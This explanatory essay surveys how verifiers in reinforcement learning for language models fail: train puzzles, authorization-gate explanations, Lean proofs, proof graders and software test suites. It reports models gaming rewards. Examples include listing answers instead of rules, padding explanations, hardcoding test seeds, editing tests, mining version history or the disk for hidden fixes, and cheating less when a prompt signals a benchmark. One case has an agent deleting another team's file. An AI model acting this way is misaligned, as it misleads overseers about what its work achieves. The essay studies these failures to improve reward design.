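Helff and colleagues detect the shortcut with isomorphic perturbation testing, which checks the same answer on a copy of the puzzle with new names for the trains and cars. In the copy, `t1` has the red car and `t2` has the blue one. The red-car rule still makes `t1` eastbound, but `eastbound(train0)` doesn't apply to either train, so it fails. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the old names and fails with the new ones. The test needs only the final answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

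Renaming still doesn't test everything the prompt asks for. A model could describe each eastbound train by all its colors and lengths, and the description would pass under any names. It would violate the instruction to find the shortest rule, but neither check measures the rule's length. The generator could also label new trains with the hidden rule and test the answer on those. That would reject some legitimate rules, because "has no blue car" fits the two-train example just as well as "has a red car" does.

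### Which models listed the trains

Each model answered 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four tiers. The table shows eight of the 16 configurations that Helff and colleagues tested. A puzzle counts as solved only if the answer also passes after renaming.

| Model | Hard puzzles solved | Shortcuts, two easier tiers | Shortcuts, medium tier | Shortcuts, hard tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 3 | 1 |
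| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the eight models they class as trained without it took any shortcuts. But two OLMo-3 models from the Allen Institute were trained with RLVR and also took none, and GPT-5 Nano took 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts. Helff and colleagues also only presume that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 reasoning models with RLVR. A better comparison is between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, because the newer model had the same training setup but more reinforcement learning. The number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13, a small increase but in the direction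 they would expect.

The results by difficulty fit the earlier reasoning that verifiers are most vulnerable on problems a policy can't solve honestly. Over 90% of shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 Nano solved 3% of the hard tier and took shortcuts on another 74%, so a check of labels alone would have scored it at about 77%. The same check would have scored GPT-5 Mini at high effort at about 68% and GPT-5 at about 50%, which reverses the order of the three models.

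More reasoning effort increased both honest solutions and shortcuts. GPT-5 Mini solved 8% of hard puzzles at low effort, 23% at medium and 44% at high. Among the hard puzzles it did not solve, the share with a shortcut rose from zero at low effort to about 9% at medium and about 42% at high.

Some answers openly listed the eastbound trains. One from GPT-5 instead wrote the list as a rule, under which a train is eastbound if it has `car0_1` or any of several other named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that optimization may encourage models to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires a rule in this form, which a plain list would not satisfy.

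### Two runs that differ only in the checker

The models earned no reward for these answers, so the counts do not show what caused the habit. To test the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps each. They rewarded one copy using the label check and the other using the check with renamed trains.

In the label-check run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the label score kept rising while the renamed score leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the other run, the two scores stayed close. The size of the gap is uncertain because each checker had only one run, on one fairly small model, but the checker was the only difference between the runs.

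The label check was deterministic and made no mistakes about labels, but training on it produced answers without rules. The repaired check is also deterministic and tests one more condition, which Helff and colleagues could add because they already knew about the lists. A shortcut based on full descriptions of the trains would need another repair.

### Why a request was blocked

The train puzzles have one known gap and one repair. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) started from a more complete reward and damaged it in seven ways to see which kinds of damage a policy would exploit.

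Arunkumar and colleagues' task concerns programs that allow or block software agents' actions. Engineers call such a program an authorization policy, but Arunkumar and colleagues also call it a gate, which avoids confusion with the policy being trained. A request to the gate has ten features, including the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the data contains passwords or other credentials. These features combine into 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a computer to run the gate on all of them. The model receives the gate's rules, one request and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision for an audit log.

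A good explanation names the features that forced the decision and leaves out the rest. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives the example of an agent that tries to email credentials to a public website. Under the rules of that paper's gate, only the email tool, the public destination and the credentials matter. The user's lack of authentication, the destructive stated intent and two earlier violations also look suspicious, but they do not affect the decision.

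The exact reward applies precision and recall to the features that an explanation cites. If $E$ is the set of cited features, $U$ is the set of features that appear in any minimal sufficient reason, and $m$ is one such reason, then

$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The reward is $F_1$, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites just the three features in the email example scores 1. If it also cites five irrelevant ones, recall stays at 1 but precision falls to 3/8, and the score drops to 0.55.

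### Seven damaged verifiers

Each damaged verifier changes one part of this calculation. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each one for 150 steps and scored every response with the exact reward in the background. Before training, the model had a true score of 0.731 on 96 requests to gates excluded from training. Where a table cell has two numbers, they come from two random seeds. In an idle step, all eight responses earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing.

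| Training reward | What is wrong with it | Final true score | Idle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome only | Checks only "allowed" or "blocked" | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | Randomly adds or drops citations | 0.821 | 0 |
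| Noise, 15% per feature | Randomly adds or drops citations | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | Randomly adds or drops citations | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated gate | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language model as reader | A language model identifies the citations | 0.865 | 26 |

The policy exploited the sufficiency and recall-only rewards by padding its explanations with extra features. Citing more features can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so the safest explanation under either reward cites nearly everything. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, while under the exact reward it fell to just under 4. One explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered, and earned 1.00 from the sufficiency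 reward. The text of the explanations also got shorter as the padding increased, so a monitor that checked only for longer text would have missed the padding.

Learning stalled under the outcome-only reward because nearly every response gave the right decision from the beginning, which left most steps idle. The verifier's score was perfect throughout, although the reasons in the explanations were no better than at the start.

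Coverage mattered more than exactness in the comparison between the sufficiency check and the check with an outdated gate. The sufficiency check makes no mistakes about its own condition, since it can test a set of features against every possible request. The outdated gate is less accurate. Removing one particular rule from a gate changes its decision on about 10% of all requests, and in training this verifier underrated the model's explanations by 0.3 or more on average. The policy still learned about as well as it did from the exact reward. Group-relative training depends mainly on which responses score higher than others, and the outdated verifier mostly ranked them correctly. It also penalized irrelevant citations, which the sufficiency check didn't.

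The verifier that included a language model also did no measurable harm. But it ran only once, and the language model only had to identify which features the text mentioned, which is much easier than grading a whole answer.

### Random and repeatable errors

At 30% noise, the true score ended as low as it did under the sufficiency reward, although the policy had no consistent error to exploit. This noise was severe, since with ten features, a 30% error rate per feature changes the citations of 97% of explanations, and a 15% rate changes about 80%. Gupta and Joshi's view that harm depends on whether a policy can reproduce an error is therefore incomplete, at least when random errors are this common.

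Their view is better supported in arithmetic, where a program can also compute the true reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with deliberately faulty verifiers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. The same was true when the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

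When the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, it did lasting damage, and the amount of damage depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models added the word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but they stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would occur, and that even a very low initial rate of false positives could lead to collapse.

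### Testing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues propose a more useful measure than the error rate. They wrote explanations of known quality, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones, and recorded how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. They call this the selection error. An exact verifier has a selection error of 0, and a coin toss has 0.5. They also recorded whether the verifier scored explanations too high on average (an optimistic verifier) or too low (a pessimistic one). They then fitted the loss in true score, compared with training on the exact reward, as

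$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error, $u$ is the share of steps that weren't idle, and $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For one sufficiency run, $s = 0.209$ and $u = 0.547$, which gives a loss of 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20. The formula does worse on the outcome-only run, for which it gives a loss of 0.07 against an actual 0.16.

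A close fit to the runs used to set the coefficients is weak evidence, so the replications matter more. Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training code and repeated the sufficiency comparison in ten further settings, some with a different base model. Training on the sufficiency reward lowered the true score every time, and by more than two standard errors in seven of the ten. But the drop ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. They tested several technical explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. Both values of $\beta$ fell by more than two-thirds. The optimistic value was still larger, but the ratio between the two was very uncertain. The test seems useful for spotting a dangerous verifier, but it can't be used to predict how much damage it will do.

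Measuring selection error also requires knowing which of two explanations is better. Where the true reward can't be computed, a developer would have to write pairs of good and bad responses by hand, and could only include the faults they thought of.

### Exact measurements, badly weighted

Even when every measurement is exact, someone has to decide how to combine them. In *Procedure without Judgment*, a model had to find the minimal sufficient reason without access to the gate's rules, by testing altered requests and candidate sets of features. The first reward Arunkumar and colleagues tried gave 0.25 each for recall and sufficiency, 0.20 for an exactly minimal answer, and 0.15 each for precision and answering properly. The model began to pad its answers within 25 steps. The reward rose slightly while the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%.

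A short calculation shows why padding raised the expected reward. Suppose the true reason has three features and the model made no penalized test requests. The exact answer earns 1.00, the same answer with one irrelevant feature earns 0.76, and an answer that omits one of the three earns 0.47. Omitting a relevant feature therefore loses more than twice as much reward as adding an irrelevant one, so a model that is unsure about a feature should cite it if the chance that it matters is above about 31%. Arunkumar and colleagues then reserved half the reward for exactly minimal answers and penalized every extra feature. Padding no longer raised the expected reward, but training still didn't clearly improve performance on new requests. One run went from 53% to 56%, and another fell to 6%.

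The $F_1$ reward has a similar weakness. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested six of their models on five real authorization policies, the one trained on the sufficiency reward cited nearly every feature. It still had the highest average $F_1$ of the six, although the differences were within the margin of error. The exact reward therefore reflects only one reasonable definition of a good explanation, and someone reading the audit log might prefer another. The reward also identifies citations by matching phrases, so an explanation that named the right features in contradictory sentences could earn the full reward.

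Both experiments used artificial tasks, and the largest model either group trained had 7 billion parameters. The authorization task also depends on a list of features short enough for a program to try every combination, which is impossible for most software or writing. Even with only ten features, the designers had to choose how heavily to penalize an irrelevant citation.

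## Machine-checked proofs

The authorization gates were small enough for a computer to try every possible request. Most mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, so a program can't try them all, but it can check a proof. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a person or a model writes a theorem in a formal language and proves it with commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an expression. Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

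The kernel gives no credit for confident wording or lucky guesses, and it can check arguments that no person has seen before. But it checks only whether a given proof establishes a given formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel can't certify that the statement means what the problem's author meant, or that the surrounding software reports the kernel's result correctly. The kernel also doesn't measure whether anyone would learn something from the proof.

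### When the formal statement is wrong

A hypothesis that can never hold makes any conclusion provable. For example, Lean correctly accepts a proof that every natural number below zero equals 7, because there are no natural numbers below zero to check.

Contradictory hypotheses are harder to notice in longer statements. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is $N$. To express "shortest", an early Lean version assumed that no number below $N$ is a period. But zero is below $N$, and it counts as a period because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and a prover only has to derive the contradiction to prove the statement. CombiBench has since corrected it.

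Subtraction causes a different problem. Lean's functions must return a value of the right type for every input, so subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, and Lean defines $2 - 3$ as 0. A problem in another benchmark, FormalMath, compares the set $M$ of numbers $a^2+1$ with the set $N$ of numbers $b^2-4b+5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers. Since $b^2-4b+5 = (b-2)^2+1$, $N$ contains everything in $M$ and also the number 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so when $b$ is 1, 2 or 3, $b^2-4b$ becomes 0 and the expression equals 5. $N$ then lacks both 1 and 2, while $M$ contains 2. The theorem to be proved is that $M$ is a proper subset of $N$, which is now false, so no correct proof exists.

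These two mistakes would affect training differently. When a hypothesis is contradictory, any response that finds the contradiction earns reward. No honest response can earn reward for proving a false statement, so the policy can only learn to exploit a loophole in the software, if there is one.

### An audit of five benchmarks

To find out how common such faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for known hazards, such as division without a guarantee that the denominator is nonzero. They ran the programs on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all.

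| Benchmark | Problems in main version | Versions checked | Findings | Mechanically proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 2 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 488 | 7 | 773 | 36 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 1 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 2 | 149 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 1 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | | 13 | 4,833 | 398 |

Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings, and many are probably harmless. For the 398 proven findings, the programs produced machine-checkable evidence, such as a counterexample. The versions overlap and one statement can trigger several warnings, so neither figure is an error rate. More than half of the proven findings came from ProverBench, where the programs flagged 199 uses of axioms or unfinished proofs. Lean accepts an axiom as true without proof, so if a problem file declares its own theorem as an axiom, a model can "prove" the theorem by citing it.

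No program of this kind can detect that a translator left something out. A 1983 olympiad problem in miniF2F requires a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but some Lean versions include only the inequality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could catch such omissions, using 92 problems with known faults. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The exact check of the proof therefore depends on an inexact check of the statement, which still needs a human expert.

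Faulty statements can raise or lower a model's measured ability. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two theorem-proving models on 20 problems with proven faults. Neither model solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but after correction one model solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, many faults had made the problems easier, and pass rates fell when the researchers used a corrected version.

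The audit also covers a failure outside the kernel. Lean has a tactic called `apply?` that searches its library for a useful lemma. Before Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0, this tactic could combine with another error so that Lean dropped the theorem before it reached the kernel and reported no problem. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, passed this way. In one, the model restated the inequality it had to prove in different notation and then called `apply?` on it. This is evidence against the claim, made in a review that Gupta and Joshi cite, that a policy can't trick a proof checker. Three proofs are too few to show that training taught the model to look for the bug.

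Strong theorem provers can also expose errors in formal statements. The AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the Lean version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) checks research theorems by having an AI auditor look for simple proofs or disproofs, since an easy proof of a hard theorem suggests a mistranslation. This works when someone knows how hard the theorem should be, but in a training run on thousands of automatically translated problems, a suspiciously easy proof would earn the reward.

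### Formalizing answers before proving them

Such a training run needs a way to produce formal statements in bulk. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for math problems without an answer key. The policy writes eight responses to a problem, and the software takes the most common final answer. One language model translates the problem and this answer into a Lean theorem, another checks that the translation is faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove it. If a proof succeeds, every response with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

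On the training problems, this pipeline had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0%. A language model that judged answers directly had lower precision (75.9%) and higher recall (96.1%). About 15% of the answers that passed the proof check were wrong, even though the kernel is about as exact as software can be. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the translation and the faithfulness check, and their other measurements fit that explanation. Extra proof attempts can't correct a mistranslated statement, and going from one attempt to 16 raised recall from about 30% to nearly 90% but left precision at about 85%.

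One of their examples suggests how a wrong answer could pass. The problem asks for the maximum of $xy(72-3x-4y)$ for positive $x$ and $y$ with $3x+4y<72$. The Lean theorem correctly states that the expression's least upper bound is 1152. But Lean assigns a least upper bound of 0 to any set of real numbers that doesn't have one. If a problem had no maximum because its values grew without limit, translating it the same way would let a model prove that the answer is 0.

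Chen and colleagues used the imperfect reward to train three models of up to 7 billion parameters. Average scores on nine benchmarks were within 0.4 points of those from training on an answer key, and 1 to 2.3 points above those from training on the language model's judgments.

Not all of this was due to the proofs. Early in one 7-billion-parameter run, 47% of problems ended without a proof, and near the end 29% still did. In these cases Chen and colleagues penalized the most common answer and divided some reward among the rest. When they rewarded the most common answer instead, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 43.9 to 34.2, and the model no longer solved any AIME problems. When an exact verifier often can't decide whether an answer is correct, much of the training depends on the reward used for the undecided cases.

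### Grading written proofs

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training data because it had no good way to check them. Later in 2025, it trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale with three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step clearly justified, 0.5 for sound logic with small errors or missing details, and 0 for a fatal error or gap. Mathematicians scored sample proofs, and the grader earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs.

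The grader could give a bad proof the right score for the wrong reasons, by inventing flaws. DeepSeek trained a second grader to check whether the flaws were real, and included its rating in the first grader's reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. Because the first grader was trained to raise this rating, the increase is weaker evidence that it invented fewer flaws than a fresh check by mathematicians would have been.

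The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Leaving out a check on format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score that the model gives itself, and $m$ is the rating of its self-assessment. Suppose $m$ is 1. If the grader gives a proof 0, the model earns 0.24 for admitting that the proof fails and nothing for calling it complete. That rewards honesty as long as the grader is right. If the grader misses a fatal error and gives the proof 1, a model that calls the proof complete earns 1, and one that admits the error earns at most 0.76.

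The grader could also keep missing the same kinds of errors. In the final two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced human scores with automatic ones, and a proof counted as correct if repeated grading turned up no confirmed flaw. A proof with an error that the grader consistently missed would then become a training example of a good proof. In DeepSeek's spot checks, the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgments.

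With a lot of computation for searching and refining, the resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the grader's scores. They suggest that, at least on contest problems, a policy can learn a great deal from an approximate grader without mainly learning to exploit its errors.

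The grader reads each problem in its original wording, so it avoids the translation errors that limited *JURY-RL*. It also gives credit for clear justification, which the kernel doesn't measure. But unlike the kernel, it can misjudge whether a proof's logic is valid.

### Proof and understanding

For a famous conjecture, the translation problem is fairly small. A mathematician who wants to rely on a long machine-written proof has to check only the formal statement and its definitions, because the kernel has checked the rest. This could let a field build on results much faster than people can read the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind similarly argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, so formally verified machine proofs expand their toolkit.

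Nguyen was responding to a declaration about what such proofs leave out. In September 2026, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. That month, Tao (2026) published a statement by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medalists warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could damage the field.

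In the effort models, proof and understanding used to improve together because people had to develop ideas to find a proof. An AI system can supply the proof without anyone developing those ideas. *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) compares this to the decline of library shelves, where people looking for one article often found a more useful one beside it.

Leading mathematicians disagree about the goal. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) accepts that people learn from working on problems, and recalls discovering a fact about differences of powers during a childhood attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem. But Gowers argues that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. For them, a proof is much closer to the true reward. In the second response on Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the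 medalists about understanding but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded a proxy for it, the number of papers.

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone might have thought of an idea. Sanderson concedes that "there will never be Lean" for these, but suggests a practical test of whether the reader can see where each new idea came from. A language model could apply that test to a proof, though its answers would be approximate, like those of DeepSeek's grader.

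## Test suites for software repair

A Lean proof covers every case its theorem describes. Most software projects have no such theorem, so agents that repair software are usually rewarded for passing tests, each of which covers a case that a programmer thought of.

Most of these tests come from the history of open-source projects. To build a task, researchers find an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer resolved, and restore the code to its state before the fix. A model reads the issue and edits the code. Its set of changes, or patch, passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the accepted human fix, called the reference patch, and doesn't break the older tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection, has 500 tasks from 12 projects.

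Developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular change, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* cites this as the reason some tests are too strict about how a solution works. Writing tests for this purpose can also make them too loose, because a developer who can see that a fix is general needs only an example or two to confirm it.

### Wrong fixes that pass

One SWE-bench task concerns Django, a framework for building websites, which mishandled a type of binary data called a `memoryview` in web responses. The reference patch converts the data with `bytes(value)`. The test uses sample data that spells "memoryview", and three other patches also pass it. The first calls `value.tobytes()`, which does the same thing as the reference. The second treats the data as text, which works on the sample but crashes on other binary data, the case the issue describes. The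 third ignores the data and always returns the word "memoryview".

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026, revised November 2026), Rajan collected these patches by asking a language model for up to three per task that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The model saw the issue, the new tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which the prompt labeled as the fix to avoid. Rajan then ran the patches the model was fairly confident in.

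A passing patch may be correct, as `value.tobytes()` illustrates, so Rajan compared each one with the reference. Rajan first discarded patches whose text matched the reference apart from spacing, comments and similar details. Another model then wrote a probe, a short script that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both versions. A task counts as hackable if some passing patch gives a different result from the reference on at least one input.

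The audit covered 49 tasks from two projects. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks with any passing patch | Hackable | Hackable on a case that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference patch | 24 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column uses a stricter standard, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be reasonable. In one task, the issue asks for a change when a list of fields is empty. The reference also covers other empty collections, so a patch that handles only lists counts as different. When Rajan read Sonnet 4's patches and counted only clear hacks, the rate was 16.3%.

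### Why the rate depends on the attacker

Both models faced the same tests, but the audit counts the tasks on which each model's search succeeded, and a model that can't write any passing patch for a task can't write a wrong one that passes. Sonnet 4 passed 14 tasks and had a patch that differed from the reference on 11 of them. Sonnet 5.5 passed about 32 and had a differing patch on about 28. The newer model's higher rate therefore comes mostly from passing more tasks.

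The rate also depends on chance and on what information the attacker has. Each of Sonnet 5.5's three runs found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but together they found 35. Hiding the reference patch cut the rate almost in half, partly because the attacker then kept solving the problem by accident. Without the reference in the prompt, 31% of its passing patches were the reference fix, and it described one of them as the "minimal true fix". The model may have remembered some of these fixes, which are public. Rajan also suggests that when a fix is small, the correct patch is often the shortest one that passes. In those cases, the shortest patch that passes the tests also works on untested inputs.

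The same link between passing and hacking makes it harder to tell whether loose tests inflate benchmark scores. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, models passed the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was nearly as large, at 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass by any means. Rajan concludes that loose tests raise scores slightly.

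Unlike these attackers, a policy in training isn't asked to cheat and normally can't see the reference patch. But it may attempt each task many more times, and training reinforces whatever passes. The audit's rates are lower bounds on the share of the 49 tasks that accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference, and they don't predict how many tasks a policy would exploit.

### Wrong fixes in training data

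Rajan also checked patches by agents that had not been told to cheat. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks in which researchers insert bugs into working code. The SWE-smith team released 5,016 records of agents' work that it had used to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model learned by imitating the records, not by reinforcement learning, but tests still acted as the reward because the team kept only records whose patches passed.

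The probes gave a clear result for 873 patches that differed from the reference in their text. Of these, 530 behaved differently on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes. A language model then reviewed the 169. It judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873) and 91 to be harmless, for example because they returned the same items in another order. It could not decide on the other 18. A second model was stricter. The share of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both models must judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if one is enough, but no person labeled any of these cases.

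Some of the wrong fixes look like deliberate shortcuts. One skips the item that the test checks, `root[4]['b'][2]`, and leaves the bug in place for everything else. Another checks for the random number seeds used in the test and returns stored answers. Others could be unintentional, such as a patch to a syntax-highlighting tool that loads only 400 of the tool's 589 language modules.

In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did, so even the reference isn't a perfect standard. Rajan found a similar share of wrong fixes (5.4%) in the training data for another model, and 2.3% in a collection that Nvidia released in October 2026. The audit does not address whether such examples harm the models trained on them.

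The rate also depends on what an auditor counts as wrong. Rajan probed 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark. About 40% behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, but three rounds of review by models confirmed only 12 patches (0.9%) as errors. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how they treat patches that differ from the reference in this way.

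### Passing by other means

These probes run the finished patch, so they can't show how the agent obtained it. An agent that copied the reference patch from the project's history would pass every comparison.

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe six ways rewards went wrong while they were building a system to train coding agents. The incidence figures date from before they added defenses.

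| Failure | Incidence | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the project's version history | 4.6–20.5% | Collapse the history into a single entry while the agent works |
| Agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Restrict network access with a firewall the agent can't change |
| Grader applies the reference patch itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
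| Grader needs network access | Not measured | Package everything that grading needs in advance |
| Project is only partly built | Not measured | Report a failed setup instead of a reward of zero |

In the first three failures, the tests don't check how the agent arrives at its fix. Programmers routinely read a project's history, and doing so is a shortcut here only because the history can contain the answer. Du and colleagues made the answer inaccessible to the agent instead of trying to teach it to leave the history alone.

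In the other three failures, the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's work, so the verifier isn't exact even about its own narrow condition. These failures probably do less harm in training than letting an agent find the answer in the history, which gives it an advantage over agents that fail honestly. If the grader applies the reference patch itself, every response should pass, and the policy learns nothing from the task. Du and colleagues caution that their defenses address only the failures they observed.

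In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models unseen problems in an environment from which the answers couldn't leak, and nearly every model still tried to recover them. Some searched the project's history for the fix, then the version-control system's data files, and then the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, as with the train puzzles. Gui argues that models acquired the habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible given the rates in *LEGO-RL*, but tests of finished models can't show where the habit came from.

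Cheating of this kind can change a measurement of ability by a large factor. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR's estimate for that OpenAI model was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

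### How the newest models compare

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, published a comparison of how often current models cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of cases and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

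The scenarios cover agents' work in general, not just software repair. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. If all these companies train heavily on programmatic rewards, the range from 0.8% to 62.8% suggests that such training doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. It doesn't show what the companies with low rates did differently.

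A low cheating rate may also depend on whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude models in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If Gray Swan's scenarios were similarly recognizable as tests, its figures would understate how often the models cheat in ordinary use.

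### What reviewers reject

An agent can write a correct patch without cheating and still leave work for a project's maintainers. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, couldn't see the tests. Its patches passed them 38% of the time, after METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human fix online. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged that a maintainer could accept none of them as they stood.

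| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

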